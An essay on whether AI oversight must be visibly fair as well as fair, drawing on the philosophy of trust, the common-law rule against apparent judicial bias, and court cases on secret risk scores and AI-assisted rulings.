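# Must AI be seen to be fair? Appearance and actual trustworthiness in AI oversight

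## What is the difference between being trustworthy and appearing so?

AI oversight means checking that AI systems do what they should and treat people properly, a job shared by regulators, courts, auditors and the organisations that run the systems. Much of this work concerns whether a system is fair. It is a separate question whether outsiders can see that it is fair, and another whether it is a problem if they can't. Courts faced the same issue with judges long before computers, and answered it with the rule that justice must be seen to be done. Whether AI systems and their overseers should meet an equivalent rule depends a good deal on what "seen" means, and people who disagree about the rule often mean different things by the word.

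Suppose a benefits agency uses a statistical model to decide claims and keeps the model secret, because fraudsters who knew its criteria would adjust their claims to match. Suppose also that the model refuses claims only on grounds the law allows, applies those grounds equally to everyone, and makes no more mistakes about one group of claimants than about another. The agency refuses a woman's claim in a letter that contains only the decision and a telephone number. She wonders whether the model counted her surname or postcode against her. It did not, but she has no way to check, and an agency whose model did count surnames against people could have sent her the same letter.

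The case is invented but plausible. In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to select claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department said that staff would make all the decisions, amid concerns about bias and transparency. A month earlier a member of parliament, Ben Spencer, had asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by "protected characteristic" (the legal term for attributes such as sex, race and disability). In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Given that answer, it had no referral rates to provide, but a claimant could not learn from the reply whether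 reviews fall evenly on different groups.

### Four combinations of fact and appearance

A system can be fair or unfair, and it can look fair or unfair. The agency in the invented case is fair but looks unfair, at least to the woman it refused.

The Apple Card is a real example of that combination, or close to one. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others complained too, including a co-founder of Apple. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, using regression, a statistical method for comparing outcomes between people who are alike in other respects, on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that women and men with equivalent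 credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had sent in a complaint. Each time the bank could name the factors it had used, such as credit score, income or missed payments, and none was unlawful. The complainants had been unable to get such explanations themselves, and the customer service agent who spoke to the entrepreneur could not give him one.

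The regulator was testing for breaches of fair-lending law, which doesn't cover every kind of unfairness, and it wrote in the same document that unequal access to credit remains a systemic problem. But it cleared the bank of the charge people had made, even though the bank had looked guilty. American Banker's *Goldman didn't discriminate with Apple Card, N.Y. regulator says* quotes the regulator's conclusion that "a perceived lack of transparency undermined consumer trust in fair credit decisions." Such misplaced mistrust does harm when people avoid a system that would have served them, or spend months fighting a decision that was right. In a 2009 lecture on auditing, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the more serious example of parents who wrongly feared the MMR vaccine and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

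In the same lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill compares those parents with the investors who entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, who was untrustworthy but looked sound. A benefits agency could also appear trustworthy without being so if it sent courteous letters and published an attractive statement of principles while running a model that quietly penalised one ethnic group. This combination is the most dangerous, because the people it harms see no reason to complain and nobody else sees a reason to investigate. Wrongdoers also work to bring it about. O'Neill points out that they have to hide their untrustworthiness, since a false promise that everyone can detect gains them nothing.

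Where a system is unfair and looks it, people suffer the unfairness but are at least likely to fight back. South Africa's automated vetting of applicants for its Social Relief of Distress grant may be an instance. A think tank, the Institute for Economic Justice, and a campaign called #PayTheGrants took the government to the High Court, which found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, and the case was still awaiting a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal when the legal scholar Mark Gaffley described it in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). (A ruling that a system is unconstitutional is not quite a finding that it is biased.)

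In the remaining case, the system is fair and looks fair. Nobody suffers from a mismatch, but showing fairness takes time that an agency could otherwise spend on claims. O'Neill tells of a midwife who complained that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever people trust. The distinction is standard in philosophy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* opens its analysis with it. In the invented case, the claimant may or may not trust the agency and its model, but whether they are trustworthy does not depend on her.

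Politicians and companies who worry about public confidence in AI tend to want more trust. O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk given at the Houses of Parliament, calls that a stupid aim, since Madoff's clients had plenty of trust. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, or in her words "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". To place trust well, people have to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter in question. She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read, but not to drive the school minibus. Because trust is given by other people, no institution can rebuild it on its own. It can only be trustworthy and provide what she calls usable evidence that it is. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to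 her, which is good evidence that it means what it says about its socks.

Software can be competent and reliable, but it is odd to call it honest, so her list needs one change before it fits a model. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) makes the same point about benevolence and integrity. Some philosophers go further and hold that we rely on machines but never trust them, since a broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but does not betray her. On that view, the claimant relies on the model, and if she trusts anyone, it is the officials who chose it. This distinction matters little for oversight. Here, trustworthiness means actually being reliable, competent and fair in the matter one is relied on for, and both an agency and its model can have it.

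Trust can also be correct by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls trust "justified" when it rests on good evidence and "well-grounded" when its object really is trustworthy, and notes that trust can be one without the other. A claimant who believes in the secret model because the letter bears an official crest has well-grounded trust with almost no justification. If the agency had shown her a convincing but forged audit of a biased model, her trust would have been justified but not well-grounded. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), engineers who study automation consider trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The claimant's trust in the crest doesn't meet that standard, because the crest would have led her to trust a bad model too.

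Researchers usually test for warranted trust by making a tool better or worse and recording how far its users go along with it. This is sensible for a factory operator who can ignore the tool, but it works badly for state benefits. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that when people have no choice, their conduct is equally poor evidence of trust and of mistrust. The woman in the invented case will keep applying whatever she thinks of the model, because she can't take her claim to another state.

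*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* argues that if nobody involved understands a perfectly safe system, people will either accept it blindly or reject it wholesale. That seems right if "nobody" is taken literally, but a user's trust can be well placed even if she understands little of the system herself. As O'Neill observes, people who know little about computers still buy them sensibly by relying on the specification, the brand and the guarantee. Trust based on such indirect evidence can be mistaken, but it isn't blind, and most practical proposals for AI oversight depend on this kind of evidence.

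### Legitimacy

A claimant may accept that the model is accurate and still object that the agency had no right to decide her case that way. Her objection is about legitimacy, which has two senses that are easily confused. Here, perceived legitimacy means people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that they should obey it. This is close to the sociologist Max Weber's descriptive use of the word, in which a regime is legitimate if its people believe in its authority. Normative legitimacy means actually having the right to decide, whatever anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out both the descriptive and normative senses, along with attempts to find a position between them, such as David Beetham's view that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs.

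Even perfectly fair results may not make an institution normatively legitimate. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a state is illegitimate if it imposes even a just social order in an inappropriate way. John Rawls held that just institutions are necessarily legitimate, although legitimate ones may be unjust. Both were writing about states, but their disagreement also applies to the agency. A follower of Pettit can say that the agency wrongs the claimant by deciding in secret, even though the decision is correct. A follower of Rawls could say this only by showing that the secrecy is itself unjust.

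Trust and perceived legitimacy tend to merge when people cannot see how a system works. In *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, a study of algorithms in courts, Flórez Rojas (2025) argues that when citizens cannot easily inspect or contest a tool, they have to rely on trust instead of judging whether the institution is reliable. If so, surveys of public confidence in an opaque system may measure little more than how people already felt about the court or agency that uses it.

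### Three meanings of "visible fairness"

The demand that a system be visibly fair can mean any of the following:

- People in fact believe that the system is fair. This is a matter for surveys and experiments.
- A fair-minded observer would believe it. This observer is an imagined member of the public, reasonable and properly informed, and no poll can find out what such a person thinks. Someone has to argue it from the known circumstances.
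- Outsiders can check it. Some form of verification (a proof, a test or an audit) is open to people who do not work for the agency or depend on it.

None of these is the same as being fair, and a system can pass one and fail another. Suppose four in five people tell a pollster that the benefits agency treats claimants fairly. The agency then does well on belief, but nobody outside can check its model, and a fair-minded observer who knew that it had refused every request for a test would have little evidence to judge it by. It is open to argument whether that observer should suspect the agency or merely suspend judgement.

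Suppose the agency now lets a university team with no ties to it test the model. The team runs 100,000 old claims through the model, finds no difference in treatment between groups and publishes the result. The observer now has good reason to trust the model. But the refused claimant, who remembers earlier scandals and has never heard of the university, may trust it no more than before.

In another version, the agency publishes everything, including the code and test data, but has bought the model from a firm that earns a fee on every refusal. Any competent statistician could check the system, but in practice years can pass before anyone does. Until then, an observer who knows about the fee has a solid reason for doubt.

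### Secrecy, complexity and who is outside

An opaque system is one whose workings outsiders cannot inspect or cannot understand. An agency may keep a model secret to stop fraudsters from gaming it, to honour a supplier's trade secrets or to protect the personal data behind it. Even a fully disclosed model can be too complex to understand. It may consist of millions of numbers, and posting them all online would not help the claimant understand it. O'Neill gives the similar example of medical consent forms, which disclose everything to patients who cannot follow them. Insiders may not understand a complex system either. O'Neill notes that the bankers who sold risky assets in obscure packages before the financial crisis turned out not to understand what they were selling.

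Different kinds of opacity need different remedies. The bank behind the Apple Card could explain its credit decisions when the regulator asked, although an entrepreneur had complained that they came from a "black box" algorithm nobody could explain. US federal law required the bank to give applicants reasons only when it refused them credit altogether. Most of the opacity he encountered came from the bank not giving its reasons, and more disclosure would have fixed much of it. Disclosure helps far less when a model is too complex to understand, because people then need a simpler model or a trustworthy interpreter. Cryptographers have also worked on ways to prove that a secret model has a stated property without disclosing any of the model.

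"Outsider" also covers several groups with different needs. The person affected by a decision wants to know the reasons for it and whether she can contest it, which overall statistics don't show. Those statistics are more useful to the general public, which has to decide whether the agency should run such a model at all. Independent experts, such as regulators, auditors and academic researchers, can understand systems that are too complex for other outsiders, but they need access, and there is little reason to trust their findings if they depend on the body they are checking. Secrecy excludes all of these groups unless someone uses legal power or a contract to get access, as New York's regulator could.

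Evidence that satisfies experts may be useless to other people. O'Neill warns against responding with two separate operations, "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". She argues that people who have proofs do not need trust. But a proof or audit that only specialists can follow removes the need for trust only for them. The claimant must still decide whether to believe the auditor, and she may know even less about the auditor than about the agency.

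## Why do courts disqualify judges who may be impartial?

Much like the claimant with the refusal letter, a litigant can read a judge's reasons but cannot know what the judge was thinking, and a biased judge can write reasons as respectable as anyone's. English courts therefore remove judges for apparent bias, meaning circumstances that would lead a reasonable onlooker to see a real possibility of bias, whether or not any bias exists. They do so even when they believe nothing improper happened, as in the case that made the rule famous.

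### The clerk who said nothing

*The King v. Sussex Justices* (King's Bench Division, 1924) reports a case that began in August 1923, when a motorcyclist named McCarthy collided with another named Whitworth. A week later Langham, Son & Douglas, a firm of Hastings solicitors, wrote to McCarthy to claim damages for Whitworth. The police separately prosecuted McCarthy for dangerous driving before the local justices, who had a clerk to advise them on the law. The regular clerk, a partner in Langham, Son & Douglas, was on holiday, so his brother, also a partner, sat as deputy. The justices' legal adviser therefore belonged to the firm that was claiming damages from the defendant over the same collision.

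McCarthy's solicitor had asked whether the regular clerk was sitting, and court staff told him only that a deputy was. He said he discovered who the deputy was when the deputy, carrying the notes of evidence, withdrew with the justices to consider their verdict. The justices convicted McCarthy and fined him £10 plus costs. When he challenged the conviction, they swore that they had reached their decision without consulting the deputy, and that the deputy had "scrupulously abstained" from mentioning the case.

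The High Court believed the magistrates but still quashed the conviction. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, held that justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done", so the outcome depended on what might appear to have happened in the consultation room. Mr Justice Lush objected to the clerk's presence there, whether or not he had given any advice.

Hewart also gave a less famous reason. The deputy was there to advise the justices if they asked, and his firm's interest meant that he could not properly do so. The justices offered his silence as proof of fairness, but Hewart thought it showed that his two roles conflicted. If a point of law had come up, the justices would have had a biased adviser or none. The arrangement therefore had a real flaw as well as looking unfair, although the flaw did no harm that day.

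The court would have let the conviction stand if McCarthy's solicitor had known about the conflict and chosen not to object in the hope of an acquittal. That exception is hard to explain if the rule exists only for the public's benefit, because a defendant's lawyer could hardly waive a protection that belonged to the public.

### From "real danger" to the fair-minded observer

Hewart also said that nothing should create "even a suspicion" of improper interference. Taken literally, this would let almost any losing party who suspected interference overturn a verdict. Later judges had to decide how strong the suspicion must be and who must hold it. In *Who is the “Fair-Minded and Informed Observer”?*, Atrill (2003) identifies these two elements as the most debated.

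In R v Gough (1993) the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, adopted a "real danger" of bias as its test. Lord Goff preferred "danger" to "likelihood" because he wanted courts to consider whether bias was possible rather than probable. He saw no need to imagine an onlooker, because the court itself "personifies the reasonable man" and would have learned facts that an observer in the public seats could not know. A year later, in Webb v The Queen, the High Court of Australia objected that this approach gave too much weight to the court's own view of the facts and too little to the public's.

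The English test in use today comes from the House of Lords' *Magill v. Porter* (2001), which lawyers usually cite as Porter v Magill. The City of Westminster had sold council homes at a discount, at a cost of £31 million according to Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence*, and an auditor was investigating whether Shirley Porter and others should repay the money. Partway through the investigation, he held a televised press conference and gave his provisional views in florid language, beside a guarded stack of ring binders with his firm's name on them. Porter argued that this made him look biased.

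Lord Hope, who gave the leading speech on the point, said that a court first finds out all the circumstances that bear on the suggestion of bias. It then asks whether a fair-minded and informed observer, having considered them, "would conclude that there was a real possibility that the tribunal was biased". Lord Hope gave no weight to the auditor's written denials of bias. Porter's own fears mattered only in deciding whether her complaint deserved investigation.

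Porter lost on this point. Lord Hope called the press conference an exercise in self-promotion, and he did not dispute a lower court's remark that a casual observer might have suspected bias. But an informed observer would also know that the auditor had stressed his findings were provisional. In his final decision, the auditor cleared three people he had provisionally meant to blame. The law therefore considers how things appear to someone who knows the facts, which can differ a good deal from a first impression.

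Lord Hope described this observer more fully in the House of Lords' *Helow v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008). She reserves judgment until she has understood both sides. She is neither unduly suspicious nor complacent, reads the article as well as the headline, and has "attributes which many of us might struggle to attain". In that case, a Palestinian asylum seeker with links to the Palestine Liberation Organisation lost before a Scottish judge, Lady Cosgrove, and then learned that the judge belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers whose journal carried fervently pro-Israeli articles. The law lords agreed that a judge who had endorsed those articles could not have heard the case. But there was no evidence that Lady Cosgrove had endorsed or even read them, so the law lords held that the observer would see no real possibility of bias. Lord Walker agreed "rather less readily"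 than his colleagues. He pointed out that Lady Cosgrove had been a prominent member at the Scottish branch's inaugural meeting, and he thought it complacent to treat the judicial oath as a cure for everything.

The bias need not be conscious. Lawal v Northern Spirit (2003) concerned barristers who sat as part-time judges in an employment tribunal and then appeared as advocates before lay members they had sat with. Nobody alleged actual bias. The law lords considered only whether a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility that the lay members subconsciously favoured a former colleague.

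### Other versions of the test

The European Court of Human Rights applies two tests of impartiality, and a tribunal must pass both. Under the subjective test, the court considers whether the judge in fact holds a personal prejudice. Under the objective test, it considers whether the tribunal offers enough guarantees "to exclude any legitimate doubt". In Hauschildt v Denmark (1989), the court added that the accused person's fear of bias is important, but the decisive question is whether that fear is objectively justified. Lord Hope relied on this case law in Porter, and the Gough test was replaced partly to bring English law into line with it.

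Australian judges have to step down more readily than English ones. Under Australia's "double might" test, from Johnson v Johnson (2000) and Ebner v Official Trustee (2000), a judge must withdraw if a fair-minded member of the public *might* reasonably fear that the judge *might* not decide the question impartially. In England, the complainant has to show what that observer would conclude. Ebner also requires the complainant to identify what could lead the judge astray and explain how it could do so. McCarthy could have identified the firm's claim for damages, then explained that a partner in the firm might slant his advice against the man it was suing.

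The Canadian test is whether there is a "reasonable apprehension of bias". R v S (R.D.) (1997) shows how much judges can differ when they apply this test to the same words. A black judge had acquitted a black youth of assaulting a white police officer, remarking that officers had been known to mislead courts and did overreact when dealing with non-white groups. A lower court found a reasonable apprehension of bias, and the Supreme Court reversed that finding by six votes to three. Four of the six thought a judge could properly use her knowledge of racism in the community to assess what had happened. The other two disagreed, but voted to reverse because they did not think she had actually relied on anyone's race.

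In the United States the leading case is Caperton v Massey (2009). The head of a coal company had spent $3 million to help elect a judge to the court that would hear the company's appeal. The US Supreme Court held by five to four that the judge should have withdrawn. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the difficulty of inquiring into actual bias is a reason for objective rules, which should rest on "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness". This is closer to Gough than to Porter, because Kennedy was concerned more with the risk of actual bias than with how things looked. Chief Justice Roberts dissented. He thought the test hopelessly vague and listed 40 questions it left open, including whether a court should take the view of a reasonable person, a reasonable lawyer or a reasonable judge. He also warned that a flood of accusations would damage public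 confidence in the courts.

English law has a stricter rule for judges with a direct interest in a case, disqualifying them automatically without asking what an observer would think. The rule applied mainly to money until the House of Lords extended it in the second Pinochet case. The law lords had heard argument from Amnesty International before ruling against Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator, who was resisting extradition to Spain. One of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, was a director of a charity linked to Amnesty. He denied bias, and there was some evidence on his side. The Justice Gap, a legal affairs magazine, points out that a month earlier he had been in a majority that allowed an execution Amnesty opposed. His colleagues still set the judgment aside, the first time the House of Lords had done so with one of its own judgments. Australia abandoned the automatic rule in Ebner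 because it disqualified judges over trivial shareholdings but did not cover large indirect interests.

### Appearance as a proxy for hidden bias

Judges give two reasons for these rules, often together. One is that the appearance of bias is evidence of actual bias. Courts can disqualify a judge for actual bias, but litigants rarely allege it and find it hard to prove, since the judge may be the only person who knows about it. If the bias is subconscious, not even the judge knows. Higgins and Levy's *Judicial Policy, Public Perception, and the Science of Decision Making* describes apparent bias as a possible "proxy for the real thing". Relying on this proxy removes some impartial judges who appear biased and misses biased judges who show no sign of it.

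A rule that disqualifies judges for apparent bias can be worth having even if most of the judges it removes are impartial. Suppose that 1,000 judges are each about to hear a case and 20 of them are biased. A test for apparent bias flags 80% of the biased judges and 5% of the others.

| | Biased | Impartial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Left to hear the case | 4 | 931 | 935 |
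| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Three in four of the removed judges were impartial. An impartial judge who is removed may well feel insulted, and would be right to say that the test was probably wrong about her. But the test lowers the share of biased judges among those who stay from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 234. If judges who have passed the same test replace the 65 who were removed, about 4 of the 1,000 cases will have a biased judge instead of 20.

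Removing 16 biased judges takes 65 changes of judge, or about four for each. Courts accept this because another judge can usually sit. The removed judge loses one case and keeps her job, nobody has found that she did anything wrong, and the parties still get a hearing. A biased judge may send someone to prison. In the Sussex case, the precaution would have been easy to take. The justices told the court that if McCarthy's solicitor had objected at the start, they would have adjourned and borrowed a clerk from a neighbouring division.

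The sums come out differently when a substitute is expensive. A judge who has managed a complicated commercial dispute for years knows things that a replacement would have to learn, and in JSC BTA Bank v Ablyazov (2012) the English Court of Appeal said that the observer would take this into account. Where nobody else can sit at all, the common law has a doctrine of necessity that lets a judge hear the case despite the appearance of bias. (An agency with only one AI model may be in a similar position.)

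The example also depends on the rates I have assumed for it being roughly right, and nobody knows the real ones.

If the test flagged 5% of biased judges, the same rate as for impartial ones, it would remove 1 biased judge and 49 impartial ones, which is no better than choosing judges at random. Higgins and Levy argue that judges have never seriously checked which circumstances predict bias. In the Locabail case (2000), the English Court of Appeal said it could not conceive of a valid objection to a judge based on grounds such as religion, ethnic origin, gender or class. It also listed grounds that would not ordinarily justify an objection, such as a judge's education or past clients. It cited no psychological research for either list.

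In one experiment that Higgins and Levy cite, more than 100 Minnesota judges assessed damages against a company that had dumped hazardous chemicals. The median award was $1 million when the company was from Minnesota and $1.75 million when it was from Wisconsin. Other research they cite shows that people tend to favour evidence that fits what they already believe. English courts usually let a judge continue after ruling against a party at an early hearing if the judge's language was temperate, but a judge can find a politely worded conclusion as hard to abandon as a rude one. This research doesn't measure the error rate of any particular ground for disqualification. But it suggests that the courts' lists of grounds reflect what a legal system can tolerate more than measured risk, since disqualifying judges for having a gender or a home state would leave no one to hear cases.

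### Appearance as a support for public confidence

The other reason for the rules is that courts depend on people's confidence. Lord Denning said in *Metropolitan Properties v Lannon* (1969) that "justice must be rooted in confidence", which right-minded people lose when they go away thinking that the judge was biased. The law lords gave the same reason in *Davidson v Scottish Ministers*, referring to the confidence of the parties as well as the public.

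This reason and the proxy argument can conflict. A grudge that a judge keeps secret doesn't damage public confidence, but it is the kind of bias a good proxy should catch. A baseless rumour about an impartial judge may damage confidence without being evidence of bias. Public confidence explains the Sussex case more easily, since the court accepted that the clerk had not interfered. The proxy argument can also explain it, if courts apply the rule to everyone because they can't rely on sworn denials from the people under suspicion.

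If the aim is public confidence, what the public thinks matters, and Higgins and Levy complain that courts have made no effort to find out. Judges invent the observer, decide what she knows and then report her opinion, and often the judge doing this is the one whose impartiality is in question. Higgins and Levy compare this to a puppet master asking the puppet what it thinks of him. Groves (2009), in *The Rule Against Bias*, likewise says the observer's objectivity is "often a mirage".

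Taylor v Lawrence (2002) is their best example. While a judge was preparing his judgment, the solicitors for one side did some work on his will without charging him. The Court of Appeal accepted that he had not known the work would be free, but said it would have made no difference if he had. It held that an observer who understood the traditions of the legal profession would find it "unthinkable" that he might favour the firm's client, though people outside the profession might find it easier to imagine.

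In *What the Fair Minded Observer Really Thinks About Judicial Impartiality*, Higgins and Levy report when members of the public would disqualify a judge. In February 2019 a polling company put a series of scenarios to representative samples of 1,028 people in the UK and 1,036 in Australia. In the scenario based on Taylor v Lawrence, 53% of the British respondents and 58% of the Australians would have disqualified the judge. For a judge who owned shares in a company that was a party, the figures were 74% and 79%. Respondents were stricter than the courts in most of the scenarios. The one clear exception was based on a case in which Australia's High Court disqualified a judge, by three votes to two, because of findings he had made against a tobacco company in an earlier case. In that scenario, 52% of the Australians would have let the judge sit.

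The survey is good evidence that the observer does not hold majority opinions, but weaker evidence about what informed people would think, because it described each scenario in one sentence. One scenario was based on Dyson Heydon, who agreed to give a lecture at a Liberal Party fundraiser while leading an Australian inquiry into trade unions. He withdrew from the lecture but refused to leave the inquiry. The survey described a judge who "attended" a party fundraiser, which makes Heydon sound more partisan than he was.

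Some respondents also changed their answers when given more information. In the scenario based on Helow, 61% of the British sample wanted to disqualify the judge. The researchers then told those respondents that there was no evidence she shared her association's hostile views. Of everyone who had answered the first question, about 38% still wanted her off the case and 36% would now let her hear it. Telling people that a new judge would cost more had less effect. In a scenario about critical comments at an early hearing, it changed the minds of only 19% of those who had favoured disqualification.

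Some critics conclude that courts should stop talking about public perception. Lakin (2025), in *Making Moral Sense of the Law on Bias*, argues that judges who claim to apply the Porter test often apply something closer to Gough. In a 2011 appeal from Belize, the majority imagined an observer who knew how the relevant board was appointed, how few candidates there were for it and who could outvote whom. Lakin thinks people would have more confidence in courts that asked openly whether a decision-maker's conduct caused unfairness, and answered according to settled principles. That approach would be more candid, but a judge asked to find actual unfairness would face the same problem that led courts to rely on appearances. If "actual" unfairness means only a serious risk of it, the judge is still relying on a proxy.

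### In defence of the observer

Robert French, a former Chief Justice of Australia, admitted in the tobacco case that referring to the observer could never disguise the fact that the court makes the assessment. He still valued her as a reminder to judges to consider how things look from outside the court. A judge who has to describe how a colleague's conduct would look to someone outside the profession may notice things that lawyers have stopped noticing. Taylor v Lawrence shows that the reminder does not always work, though the law lords in Lawal accepted that an outsider could know all about a legal tradition and still see a risk in it.

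Courts also have good reason not to let opinion polls decide when to disqualify a judge. AUSPUBLAW's *Apprehended bias* (2015), a critical commentary on the Heydon affair, finds a wide gap between the legal standard and the public's but still opposes handing the test over to "the vagaries of public opinion". Higgins and Levy's own survey supports this position, since 46% of Australians and 41% of Britons would have disqualified a Muslim judge from hearing a Muslim's claim of religious discrimination. Higgins and Levy did not ask the same question about a Christian judge, so they could not tell whether the answers reflected hostility to Muslims or a view about religious belief in general. Either way, a court that followed such opinions would be removing judges for their religion. The fair-minded observer test protects judges and litigants from unwarranted suspicions of this kind.

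The more the observer in this defence differs from real people, the less her approval can show that real people have confidence in the courts. At most, it shows that they would have good reason to. Giving people good reason for confidence may be the more sensible aim, for the reasons O'Neill gives about trust, but it is not the aim judges usually state.

Higgins and Levy do not want polls to settle the matter either, and propose a code, drawn up with evidence from psychologists and the public, that would list when judges must step down and when they need not. Failing that, they ask for the smaller change of having a different judge decide whether the accused judge may sit. In both countries, 48% of respondents said an independent judge should have a role in the decision, while 26% of Britons and 33% of Australians said the accused judge should. When a member of Australia's High Court suggested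 this reform in Ebner, most of his colleagues rejected it because they doubted one judge had the power to stop another on the same court from sitting.

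## How have courts judged decisions made with AI?

Judges devised the apparent-bias tests for people, mostly other judges. Litigants now also complain about software, such as a secret formula that rated them or a chatbot that may have written the ruling against them. No court applied an apparent-bias test in any of the cases below. Some cases concern error, because the decision may have relied on wrong information. Others concern delegation, because the person appointed to decide may have let a machine do it. Several judges mentioned appearances, but only to support another ground.

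### Scores that people could not check

In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. It rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sent him to prison for six years.

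In *State v Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not tell whether his COMPAS scores were accurate because Northpointe, the company behind the tool, treated the weight it gave each factor as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers and records used to produce the scores, and that other factors independently supported the sentence. Stolper (2026), in *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Article 6*, points out that the court relied on the tool being advisory, which left judges free to disagree with it.

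The court ruled that the scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required every sentencing report that includes them to carry written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that researchers in some studies have questioned whether COMPAS overrates the risk from minority offenders. A judge can learn from these warnings that a score may be wrong, but not how much to adjust it for a particular defendant. Justice Shirley Abrahamson's colleagues had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief. She agreed with the result but wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

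Teachers in Houston did better in court a year later. Their school district rated them partly on scores that a software company, SAS, calculated from their pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept its formula secret, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert got more access to the code than any individual teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores.

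In Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District (2017), a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, held that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right, and so risked losing their jobs by mistake without the fair procedure that the US Constitution guarantees. Smith did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public body's use of a secret formula is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. He rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims and decided only that this one could go to trial. The district settled before trial, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

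Both cases concern people's chance of finding errors. Smith did not require the teachers to prove that any score was wrong, so his ruling is the strongest support among these cases for a rule that outsiders must be able to check a system. But the ruling protects people who stand to lose something, and gives the general public no right to inspect the formula. It is also consistent with Loomis losing, since his scores were one factor among several and a judge still had to justify the sentence without them.

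### Who made the decision?

When a judge uses a chatbot, the parties may wonder whether the judge or the chatbot decided the case. Judge Christopher McNall of the UK's First-tier Tribunal addressed this unprompted in VP Evans v HMRC (2025), where he used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the papers before ruling on an application for documents in a tax dispute. There was no hearing, and he did not have to assess any witness's honesty. He disclosed his use of Copilot in the decision, although guidance for judges did not generally oblige him to describe his preparatory work. He wrote that he had treated the summaries as a first draft and checked them, that he had not used AI for legal research, and that the judgment was his own.

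Nobody had challenged McNall, so the decision doesn't settle whether judges may work this way. It also rests on his own word about himself, a kind of assurance that Lord Hope gave no weight in the Porter case. But McNall volunteered a fact that was more likely to invite a challenge than to prevent one, and the parties could compare his account of their arguments with what they had written.

John LaPaglia lost an arbitration against Valve, the company that runs the games store Steam, and asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had outsourced it to AI. According to his petition, the award relied on facts that nobody had put in evidence, and the arbitrator had told the parties about using ChatGPT to write an article. LaPaglia's side also asked ChatGPT whether a passage of the award looked machine-written and got a yes, which is weak evidence.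 The court dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the allegations were true or would have justified setting the award aside.

A Quebec court decided such a case, ARIHQ v Santé Québec, on 22 April 2026. A supported housing provider and the association representing it had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from the public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because they had missed a 90-day deadline. The court found that the legal authorities he based his own reasoning on did not exist. Some of the reference numbers led to unrelated cases.

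Quebec's courts do not review whether an arbitrator got the merits right, so an ordinary mistake of law would not have been enough to annul the award. According to Schafler, Howie and colleagues (2026), in *Superior Court of Québec*, the court instead asked whether there had been a breach of the agreed procedure that affected the integrity of the process, and then how serious the breach was and what effect it might have had on the award. The parties had picked this arbitrator and were entitled to his own reasoning. The court inferred from the invented sources, on the balance of probabilities, that he had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. It annulled the award and told the parties to choose another arbitrator.

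That inference is reasonable but not certain. An arbitrator could make up his own mind and then ask a chatbot for cases to support his view, which would be careless but would not delegate the decision. The court also mentioned appearances, saying that the failing was likely to damage the parties' confidence in the result and in arbitration generally. But it relied on this only after finding a real breach, and it added that not every decision with false references should be set aside. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the award might have been upheld if the invented authorities had been a minor matter.

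India's Supreme Court took a stricter line that July in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). An insolvency tribunal had cited six precedents. Three did not exist, and the other three did not contain the passages attributed to them. The bank swore that its lawyers had not supplied the precedents, and an appeal tribunal had upheld the ruling without noticing the problem. The Supreme Court set both decisions aside. It declared that a ruling which relies on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the result.

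Lord Hewart similarly quashed the Sussex conviction even though the clerk had said nothing. But he acted on what might appear to have happened in private, while the Indian judges acted on an error that anyone could confirm by looking up the citations. Their ruling is about error, though the remedy is very strict.

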